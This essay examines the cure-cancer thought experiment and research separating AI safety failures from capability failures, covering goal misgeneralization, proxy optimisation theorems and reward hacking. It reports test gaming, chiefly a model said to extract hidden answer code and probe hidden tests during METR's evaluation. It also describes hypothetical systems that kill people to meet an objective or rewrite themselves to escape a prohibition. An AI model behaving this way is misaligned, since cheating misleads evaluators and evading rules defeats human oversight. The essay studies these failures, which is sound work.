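# Why AI safety failures are treated as more severe than capability failures: the cure-cancer thought experiment

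## The cure-cancer thought experiment and the argument it supports

In the cure-cancer thought experiment, a familiar example in AI safety, someone asks a very capable AI system to cure cancer, and the request goes wrong in one of two ways. The system may return a worthless compound, in which case chemists make it, find that it does nothing to a tumour, and resume their earlier work. Or the system may eliminate cancer by killing everyone who could get it. The second outcome looks far worse, and some people take that difference as a reason to work on safety separately from making AI systems good at their tasks.

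Cancer is a natural choice of example because nearly everybody wants a cure and the companies building AI say they will deliver one. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, lists the promise of a cancer cure among the most common arguments that company executives give for building superintelligent AI.

### Killing everyone as the best plan

Scott Alexander set out the example step by step in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers loosely adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is a mind much more intelligent than any human. Alexander was answering people who think that computers only do what their owners command, so a superintelligence would be safe as long as the right people built it first. He was not comparing safety failures with capability failures.

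Alexander begins with the difficulty of giving the command. Nobody can give the system a full list of steps, because anyone who knew them all could cure cancer without it. Its owners have to give it a final goal and let it choose the intermediate actions, which might start with experiments on how proteins fold. But the goal "cure cancer" does not determine which line of research to pursue. Suppose that work on protein folding is very likely to cure 50% of cancers, while genetic engineering is moderately likely to cure 90%. To choose, the system needs a way to trade off how much cancer remains, how quickly it gets the result, and how likely it is to succeed. In Alexander's example, the system considers only these three factors.

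Medicines help some patients and not others, take years to invent and distribute, and may not work at all. Hacking into a nuclear base and launching the missiles at everyone in the world would eliminate cancer completely, because nobody would be left to have it. It would also be quick, and nuclear weapons are reliable, unlike experimental drugs. Killing everyone therefore beats medicine on all three considerations, so changing their weights would not change the plan. The problem is that these considerations leave out the thousands of other things that people take into account without noticing.

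The story doesn't require the system to be malicious or to make a mistake in reasoning. Alexander grants that the system would know its owners would object, but he holds that knowing this would not change what it pursues.

The catastrophe in the story, however, requires both the defective goal and the power to launch the missiles. Alexander says that an AI only as smart and powerful as an ordinary human would have no better options than ordinary humans have, such as becoming a doctor or going into pharmaceutical research. If that AI had the same defective goal, it might spend years in a laboratory and look like a model employee.

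### Other versions

In one variant, the system's designers give it a module that measures how much cancer it has cured, and they base its rewards on the reading. The surest way to get a high reading is to break into the module and set it to the largest number its memory can hold. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. So far nobody is hurt, and the result is closer to the worthless compound than to the nuclear war. The harm begins when the system seeks more memory to hold a bigger number, a pursuit that no longer has anything to do with disease. A superintelligent system could get that memory by taking over the world's computers and then turning other things into computers.

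In another variant, the system does look for a medicine, but the research itself causes the harm. People often credit this variant to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence*, an interview with Russell syndicated from *The Times* of London, describes a system that reads everything published on the disease, forms hypotheses, and decides that the fastest way to find a cure is to give every living person a tumour and test treatments on them. Koch's newspaper column, *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, explains that giving everyone the disease would let the trials run in parallel. Both passages are journalists' paraphrases, so some of the details may be the journalists' own.

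The forced trials are a better test case than the missiles in one respect. A reader can dismiss the nuclear version as a play on words, since no one means a world without people when they talk about curing cancer. Forced trials might produce a real medicine that works for every later generation, so the objection to them can't be that the system misunderstood the word "cure".

In the Mindscape podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, the host brought up the threat from "artificial stupidity". Russell replied that he meant the opposite. The algorithm does its work extremely well, but "we are specifying its work incorrectly". He gave the example of a machine whose only objective is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest method is to get rid of the humans whose economic activity produces the gas. If the machine is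 also forbidden to kill anyone, it can use a decades-long social media campaign to persuade people that having children is immoral, after which the species dies out. This example has the same structure as the cancer story, which suggests that the story does not depend on anything peculiar to medicine.

### Terms

In all these cases, the stated objective differs from the intended one. The *stated objective* is what people told or trained the system to achieve. The *intended objective* is what they wanted, including everything they left unsaid. On Mindscape, Russell gives the example of a passenger who says "take me to the airport". If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, the passenger does not want a 200-mile detour that arrives an hour after the flight has left. A human driver knows when to give up, even though the instruction doesn't mention it. Alexander similarly argues near the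 end of the *Superintelligence FAQ* that people really want better lives for everyone, and that curing cancer in the normal way is one means to that.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the intended objective that can diverge from it, like the reading on the tampered module. Social media companies use click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see, as a proxy, and their algorithms maximise it. In a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell argues that an algorithm gets the most clicks by changing its users, rather than simply by showing them things that interest them. According to mathematical models that he and his colleagues built, the algorithms learn to turn people into users who click more readily on whatever comes next. He calls the evidence from real data suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep most of that data to themselves.

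The *baseline* for measuring harm is the state of the world if the system had done nothing. In the cancer case, people in that world keep falling ill and dying while human researchers keep working on the disease. A worthless compound does almost no harm relative to this baseline, even though patients whom a real cure would have saved go on to die. The same compound looks like a disaster when compared with a world that has the cure. The thought experiment implicitly uses the first comparison. That choice is reasonable, since a system that finds no cure has not given anyone cancer, but it is part of the reason a nonsense answer seems to do so little harm.

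A *capability failure* occurs when a system fails to achieve the objective it was given because its output is useless, wrong or incoherent. A *safety failure* occurs when a system pursues or achieves its objective by means that cause serious harm. "Serious" has to be vague, because nearly every cancer drug harms the people who take it, and nobody counts nausea as a safety failure in this sense. The *asymmetry claim* is that safety failures are, other things equal, much more harmful than capability failures.

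### The missing cell

Two questions are in play: whether the system achieves its stated objective, and whether serious harm results. They give four possible outcomes.

| | No serious harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective achieved | Success: a medicine that works, tested on volunteers | Safety failure: cancer ends because everyone is dead |
| Stated objective not achieved | Harmless capability failure: a worthless compound that the laboratory discards | Harmful incompetence: a worthless compound that patients take in place of a treatment that works |

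The thought experiment compares the top right cell with the bottom left. These differ in both respects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of one from the other. The harmful outcome is worse than the harmless one, but that follows from the column headings, whether or not the system achieved anything. To support the asymmetry claim, one also needs to know how many capability failures fall in the bottom right cell and how much damage they do.

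The thought experiment leaves out harmful incompetence, a capability failure that does serious harm. Such a failure can happen by ordinary means. The *Superintelligence FAQ* points out that a superintelligence locked away from the world could still affect it through a cancer cure, since its owners would mass-produce whatever chemical it gave them and inject it into millions of people. Alexander has a hostile system in mind, but an honest mistake would reach just as many patients the same way, and the difference would matter little to them.

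The bottom right cell also includes a system that forces trials on the population and finds no cure. It fails to achieve its objective, but the harm comes from its methods, not from a wrong answer. This is also a safety failure under the definitions above, which cover harmful pursuit of an objective as well as harmful success. Classifying a failure therefore requires knowing where the harm came from as well as which cell it falls in.

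The rows refer to the stated objective. If they referred to the intended objective instead, the dead world would move to the bottom row, because nobody intended it, and would share a cell with the bad drug. That reading is a starting point for anyone who wants to treat every safety failure as a case of a system not doing its job.

### The argument in premises

Put as an argument, the thought experiment comes to this:

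1. When a system asked to cure cancer produces nonsense, the world stays near the baseline.
2. When a system achieves the stated objective by harmful means, the world does not stay near the baseline, and may end up very far below it.
3. The remedies differ. Making a system better at reaching its objective reduces the first kind of failure, and does not by itself reduce the second.
4. So safety is a distinct concern, which needs work that the effort to build capable systems will not supply.

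The first premise holds for a laboratory that tests compounds before anyone takes them. It depends on the checks between an AI's output and a patient, and incompetence becomes harmful when those checks are missing.

Russell (2022) gives the plainest support for the second premise in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He writes that a highly competent machine, combined with humans who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly, is enough to assure catastrophe. This is too strong as stated, because people give incomplete instructions to competent agents all the time and the result is usually a minor mistake. The claim is much more plausible when restricted to the systems Russell is writing about, which are general-purpose, far more powerful than their owners, and acting outside the laboratory. The second premise should include the same restriction,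 since "may end up very far below" is true of systems with enough reach to cause such a result.

The third premise matters most to the conclusion, because the first two bear only on how much is at stake and cannot show that safety is separate work. Russell defends something close to the third premise when he observes that research so far has aimed at systems that are better at making decisions, which is not the same as making better decisions if the machine's objective and ours differ. If he were wrong, and every improvement in a system's ability to find cures also improved its grasp of what people had left unsaid and its tendency to act on it, ordinary progress would prevent safety failures, however severe, and there would be no separate work to do. If he is right, there would be separate work to do even if the two kinds of failure were equally bad.

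### Severity, total harm and separate effort

People who use the example tend to slide between three claims. The asymmetry claim concerns severity: how bad one failure of each kind is. A different claim concerns the total expected harm from each kind, which depends on frequency as well:

expected harm = number of uses × probability of failure per use × average harm per failure

In an invented example, a medical system answers a million questions in a year. One answer in a hundred is wrong in a way that causes one unit of harm, for a total of 10,000 units. On average, one answer in a million involves a safety failure that causes 1,000 units, for a total of 1,000. Each safety failure is a thousand times worse than each wrong answer, yet the wrong answers do ten times as much harm overall. If a safety failure caused a billion units instead, safety failures would do 100,000 times as much harm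 as wrong answers. The nuclear version of the story in effect makes the harm from a safety failure as large as possible, but it doesn't give the probability needed to calculate the total harm.

Whether a kind of failure deserves separate work depends on how much harm that work would prevent beyond what people would prevent anyway, rather than on the total expected harm. A company that sells worthless compounds loses its customers, so it already has a strong reason to fix the problem. It has less reason to fix a failure that harms strangers or hasn't appeared yet. Separate work on such a failure could therefore be justified even if its total expected harm is smaller. But if no available research would reduce a large expected harm, that harm is a poor reason to fund the research, though it may be a good reason not to build the system.

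## How to tell a capability failure from a safety failure

To tell a safety failure from a capability failure, researchers have mostly looked at whether the system was still competent when things went wrong and, if so, what it was using its competence for. The amount of damage is a poor guide, because a capability failure such as wrong dosing advice can kill many patients, while a safety failure such as pursuing the wrong goal in a video game hurts nobody.

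### Benign and malign failures

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished *benign* failures from *malign* ones. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation. In a malign failure, it keeps behaving competently but applies its intelligence to a goal nobody intended.

Christiano called some failures "benign" because their errors don't systematically work against what people value. He compared them to human incompetence, which can still be catastrophic when the stakes are high.

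He also accepted that the line is sometimes blurred. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches through every possible plan for the one that best fits its prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is an ordinary mistake. But the winning plan may score highest only because of that mistake, in which case a small capability failure has led a powerful search to optimize for the wrong target.

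Vladimir Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019), a short note that cites Christiano's two terms, draws the distinction by measuring robustness on two axes. Robustness is how well a system keeps working in situations unlike those in its training. Engineers usually treat it as one quantity, the gap between performance in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Mikulik pointed out that a system can score badly in a new situation either because it breaks or because it competently achieves some other objective, and that a single number doesn't show which happened. He proposed one axis for capability and another for alignment, meaning how well the system's objective still matches the one people trained it for.

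Making a system harder to confuse is therefore an improvement only if its objective holds up equally well. Mikulik wrote that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. The machine that gives everyone a tumour to run its drug trials is an obvious example. He conceded that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes, whereas the single number is easy to calculate.

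### Agents and devices

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) proposed a formal test for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. *Goal misgeneralization* happens when a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

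The test first needs a way to decide whether a system is pursuing any goal at all. The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). People find it natural to explain a planet's orbit by mechanics and an animal's movements by what the animal wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls these the physical stance and the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* turns them into two statistical hypotheses. The first describes a system as a *device*, using a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. The second describes it as an *agent*, using the function it optimises or, more loosely, what it is trying to get. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an agent produced a given record of behaviour.

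The comparison uses two quantities:

p_agt = the sum, over all candidate objectives, of (probability of the behaviour if the system pursues that objective × prior plausibility of the objective)

p_dev = the sum, over all candidate fixed rules, of (probability of the behaviour if the system follows that rule × prior plausibility of the rule)

p_agt is high when the behaviour is what one would expect from something pursuing one of the listed objectives, and p_dev is high when a mechanical rule with no aim would produce it. Langosco and colleagues say a system misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average. If the reward is low and p_dev is greater, the system has lost its capability. The same calculation also ranks the candidate objectives, which gives a best guess about the goal the system is pursuing.

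They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of movement. The middle columns show negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Movement | Agent explanation (−log p_agt) | Device explanation (−log p_dev) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
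| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly identifies the wanderer as the only non-agent and the system that heads for the old location as an agent with the wrong goal. But Langosco and colleagues scripted the movements to fit the categories, so the experiment shows only that the formula can sort clear examples. They acknowledge that choosing a sensible list of objectives is generally hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. In their video-game experiments, they judged the failures by outcome instead.

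A more basic limit is that the test requires low reward, whereas a machine that was trained to minimise cancer and then killed everyone would earn a perfect one. Langosco and colleagues treat such cases as a different problem, reward misspecification, in which unintended behaviour scores highly because the reward is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates the two problems in the same way. Misspecification is a gap between the intended objective and the stated one, while misgeneralization is a gap between the stated objective and the one the system learned. As an example of misspecification, the report describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The system stays competent under either problem, so both belong on the malign side of Christiano's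 line.

### The coin, the gem and the keys

Langosco and colleagues published an example of misgeneralization in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

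"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counts the two kinds of failure separately in its CoinRun experiment. A capability failure is when the agent dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. These failures were counted on levels like the ones in training. Goal misgeneralization is when the agent misses the coin but reaches the end, and it was counted on levels with the coin in a random place. Because the two rates come from different levels, they are not shares of one total.

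An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this comparison predicts, so the coin may have influenced their behavior somewhat.

Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels were much better at pursuing it, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further. The great variety in the standard training levels had taught agents to handle new obstacles, but not to prefer the coin, because in those levels going to the coin and going to the right-hand end always earned the same reward.

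The agent's new behaviour could mean that it was trying to move right or that it was trying to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the trained network also had a component called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. The agent's movements fit the goal of moving right, the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, and the reward was for the coin, so even this small system may not have had a single goal.

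In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues say that this is goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was meant to collect lines. If its designers had wanted yellow things, the same behaviour, with the same training reward, would count as a success, so the classification depends on their unstated intention.

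In the third game, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory, in the corner of the screen. This seems to be partly competent pursuit of keys and partly confusion about what a key is, so it doesn't fit naturally into a count with two categories.

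### What the system could have done

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, require that the system be able to do the intended task, a condition Langosco and colleagues had left out. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task in a given setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording the prompt or training the model a little more on a small amount of data.

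Under their definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal rather than the intended one.

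One agent in their paper shows both a capability failure and a safety failure. It has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that already knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it crossed the terrain skilfully but followed the partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties.

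Another example, from a language model, looks much more like stupidity. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It gave the correct answer once the user told it "6", so it could evidently do the arithmetic. Shah and colleagues conclude that it had learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering. This is goal misgeneralization under their definition, so the category extends well beyond dangerous behavior.

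The extra condition changes how some cases are classified. One example is the system that forces drug trials on the population and finds no cure, if no amount of tuning would have enabled it to find one. Under the definition from Langosco and colleagues, it may well count as pursuing the wrong goal, since its reward is low and its behaviour is clearly directed at something. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure because it couldn't have done what people wanted. Its methods make it a safety failure under either classification, and asking whether it was able to do the task won't reveal that.

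*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also defines goal misgeneralization so that the agent must remain robustly capable in the new setting, and notes that its failure is then "not just a capability failure". More generally, the paper shows that training that does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one may produce an agent that pursues the different goal outside training. CoinRun is a small example of this.

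Sometimes a model clearly acted competently when it failed, and the dispute is over the cause. OpenAI used human preferences to train InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful questions, so it had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and they may have rewarded this kind of reply. In that case the model was doing what it was trained to do, and the mistake was in the instructions to the raters. Only the training records could show which explanation is right, since the reply would look the same either way.

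### One behaviour, many explanations

The hardest objection to all these tests is that behaviour alone is never enough to determine both a system's goals and how good it is at achieving them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but the theorem holds for any policy, meaning any rule that picks an action in each situation.

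A policy can be split into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns values to actions in different situations, and the planner turns the reward function into a policy. A perfect planner picks the best actions, and a poor one makes mistakes. A theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is will always meet this condition.

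Behaviour alone rules out few explanations of what an agent wants and how rational it is. Suppose a woman takes the stairs every morning. She may want nothing and climb them by reflex. She may value doing exactly what she does and be perfectly rational. Or she may hate every step and be perfectly irrational, so that she always picks the action she values least. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Similarly, we can describe the machine that launches the missiles as pursuing a world without cancer brilliantly, or as trying to protect human life and failing badly.

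To choose between the accounts, an observer needs assumptions that don't come from the observations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Watching for longer cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest account is not enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd accounts are among the simplest, and that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an account about as simple as the original.

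The test that compares agents with devices makes such assumptions. In the grid experiment, Langosco and colleagues listed the possible goals in advance, each a square the system might be trying to reach, and assumed that an agent heads for its square apart from some random moves. Someone who allowed perfectly perverse agents could explain the same paths by different goals. Some assumption is unavoidable, so this isn't a reason to reject the test, but its results are only as reliable as the list of goals and the model of how agents go wrong.

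Readers of *2-D Robustness* raised the same problem in the comments. One asked why two axes are better than one if a policy has no unique division into a planner and a reward. Another replied that the theorem rules out finding that division from observed behaviour without further assumptions, but that people routinely have other information. They can often tell whether a colleague failed through incompetence or because he has different aims. With an AI system, they can try fine-tuning or a different prompt. Sometimes they don't need to guess the objective, because a person wrote it down. If a robot plans by searching through possible movements and fails on a new task because its search never finds a good plan, it is natural to call that a capability failure.

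This reply seems right for most practical purposes. If a slightly different prompt turns a bad answer into a good one, the system already had the ability. If the system needs nearly as much training as one that starts from nothing, it probably lacked the ability. The evidence is weaker when tuning fails, since the researchers may have tuned the system badly. This evidence also answers only half of the question, because it can show that a system could have done the task but not what the system was doing instead.

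One defect can cause both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies systems that set themselves intermediate targets and then work towards them. Such a system may wrongly estimate that it can reach a target. The error reflects an inaccurate model of its own abilities, and it also makes the system more likely to choose a target it should have rejected. Correcting such errors therefore reduces both capability failures and goal failures. The two axes can still be useful for describing behaviour when the failures share a cause.

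### How to score a cheat

In June 2026, the choice between the two labels changed a headline measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was measuring the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

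GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Elsewhere, it included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected this behavior, known as reward hacking, at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software set-up.

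| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model does the task it was given. But the resulting number combines runs in which the model could not solve the problem with runs in which it may never have tried. Counting the run as a success credits the model with an ability it may not have, since finding the answer in the test files doesn't show that it could have written the program. Discarding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

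Other sources of error are much smaller. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, found that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of human completion times were systematically wrong by about as much as one person's time differs from another's, whereas changing the treatment of cheating moves the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of at least 24.

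METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Because the runs left the question open, it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is an example of the commenter's reply in practice. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

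One can also measure a model's tendency to cheat directly, as the non-profit Center for AI Safety does with its CheatBench benchmark. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating probabilities of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. Such numbers partly provide the second scale that Mikulik lacked in 2019, though they cover only one kind of misbehaviour. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, and Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb cheating. A low score under one set of instructions may therefore not carry over to another.

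## Why pursuing an incomplete objective well can do more harm than failing

A model that cheats on a coding test mostly makes the test result unreliable. The machine in the cure-cancer thought experiment also scores well, but it does so by using up things that nobody included in its objective. A system that fails outright can then leave people better off than one that achieves its objective.

### Three plans and one score

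The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives working hard on medicines a 50% chance of curing cancer within five years, and launching the missiles a 100% chance of ending it today. It gives no figure for nonsense, but the chance that nonsense would cure cancer is plainly zero.

| Plan | Chance of ending cancer | When | Rank on Alexander's criteria | Rank by what people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 100% | today | 1 | 3 |
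| Medicines | 50% | within five years | 2 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 0% | never | 3 | 2 |

The criteria rank medicines above nonsense, as people do. Their only error is to rank the lethal plan first instead of last. If a system with this defective objective could choose only between the other two plans, it would do what its owners hoped.

The harm therefore depends on the *option set*, meaning the plans that the system can both think of and carry out. Alexander assumes that the system can get into the nuclear base when he gives the missiles a 100% chance of success. If it had only a 1% chance of getting in, medicines would be more likely to work. A system that chose by probability alone would switch to the missiles once that chance passed 50%, with no change in its objective. If it also took speed into account, it would switch at a lower chance.

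Adding plans to the list an AI chooses from can never lower the best score on it. If the score covered everything people care about, a longer list would never leave them worse off. With an incomplete score, each new plan is another chance for a terrible one to score highest.

People can also try to shorten the list by forbidding the worst plans. Alexander imagines a rule against killing anybody. The system's best option is then to reprogram itself to drop the rule or, if its owners forbid that too, to build a copy of itself without it. Each prohibition removes one plan without changing how the system ranks the others, so the system turns to medicines only when its owners have blocked every lethal plan that outranks them. A broader rule, such as "Cure cancer without causing any humans to die", could rule out a real cure, because one of the million people it saved would no doubt go on to murder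 someone.

### When an incomplete objective must do harm

Alexander's criteria leave out nearly everything, so a critic could reply that a more careful objective would not cause harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when leaving out even one thing causes harm.

In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world. The human's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. No attribute i can fall below its floor, b_i. A robot, which stands for any AI agent, receives a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes. It gradually moves the world through feasible states so that the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

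Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Suppose the proxy omits privacy and some privacy is left. The robot could give up a little more of it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, so the state is not final. Reaching the minimum may not be a disaster, since it could be quite tolerable.

The main theorem covers the disasters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *u-costly* if it is bound to take utility down to u or below. More exactly, if the proxy converges to its highest value, utility ends up no higher than u, and if the proxy only keeps returning towards that value, the lower limit of utility is no higher than u. The theorem says that two statements are equivalent:

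- For every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.
- For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

A compact set is closed and bounded. Here this means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

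The proof that the first statement implies the second starts from the feasible state that scores highest on the proxy among those worth at least u. (Compactness guarantees that there is one.) Lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly from that state frees resources to raise a mentioned one. If the floor is low enough, the new state is feasible, and it has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least u. A robot that gets close enough to the proxy's highest value, however it searches, must therefore end up in a state worth less than u.

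The order of the conditions matters because B can depend on u. The theorem is that for any level of harm, optimization will do at least that much if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, not that one particular world becomes infinitely bad.

When the compactness condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the change in utility divided by the change in C when the attribute rises slightly, which is roughly how much good an extra unit of resources does when used on that attribute. The condition holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, if raising any attribute always uses resources at more than some fixed positive rate, and if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero.

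The paper's own example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Utility rises at first and later drops below its starting level, as it does for every other pair of attributes. But the loss is limited because negative amounts also count toward the cap when squared, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. If the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, its maximum gives each of them about 7.07 and the others nothing, for a total utility of 14.1, compared with a best possible 20.

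The theorem assumes that the objective is incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an earlier paper that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, argues that such incompleteness is a fundamental problem and not merely poor engineering. Economists and legal scholars have long known that contracts between people are also incomplete.

### A worked example

Two attributes are enough to model the cancer case. Let x be cancer control and y be everything else people value. Ten units of resources are divided between them, so x + y = 10. The proxy is x alone. Suppose first that the true value is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling either attribute then always adds the same amount of value, and the value falls without limit as either attribute approaches zero. The last column uses square roots instead of logarithms.

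| What the system does | x | y | ln x + ln y | √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces nonsense, so nothing changes | 1 | 9 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| Stops at the best point | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| Continues | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| Continues | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| Continues | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| Uses everything | 10 | 0 | no lower limit | 3.16 |

With logarithms, the system leaves people better off than nonsense until x reaches 9. All the net harm comes from the last unit of resources. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 improves cancer control by less than 1% and costs 2.29 units of value, more than twice what people would gain by moving from nonsense to the best point. (Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so only differences between the numbers matter.)

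The theorem requires a utility function that is defined for all real numbers, but logarithms are defined only for positive numbers. The example fits if the attributes are ln x and ln y, since these can decrease without limit.

With square roots, using everything lowers the value only from 4 to 3.16. Pursuing the proxy to the end is still worse than producing nonsense, but the loss is less than one unit and can't get larger, because y cannot fall below zero, and the world is still tolerable when y is zero. If the true value were x + y, every division would be worth 10 and the system could do no harm.

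The unbounded harm therefore comes from the assumption about value. Logarithms seem more suitable if y includes people's lives, since no amount of cancer control makes up for losing all of them. Square roots might be closer if y is only the budget for research on other diseases. The thought experiment involves the loss of lives, but pursuing many real proxies leads to losses more like that of a research budget.

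### Proxies that name everything

Listing every attribute would not be enough to solve the problem. Neth objected that the 2021 model covers only proxies that omit attributes. In response, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates.

Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. If the attributes are bounded, unlimited optimization of some proxy of this kind will bring human value to a level η or below exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less. In their example, a restaurant's AI optimizes for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but its objective can still be highest when it serves as many meals as possible and completely sacrifices satisfaction.

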